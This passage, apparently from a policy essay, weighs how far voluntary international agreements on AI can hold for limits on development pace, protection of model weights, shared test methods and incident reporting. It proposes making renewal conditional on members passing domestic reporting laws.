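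The objection is more serious for some subjects than for others. Voluntary limits on the pace of AI development would be fragile, because a company or country that kept them could fall behind one that did not, so governments should not treat a pledge to limit pace as a substitute for a treaty. The same is true to a lesser extent of protecting model weights, which is expensive. The objection is weaker for shared test methods, because legislators can refer to them in a law. Incident warnings depend on domestic reporting laws to work well, so an agreement on them should increase the pressure to pass such laws. Members could add to that pressure by agreeing to renew the agreement after three years only if each of them has passed one.
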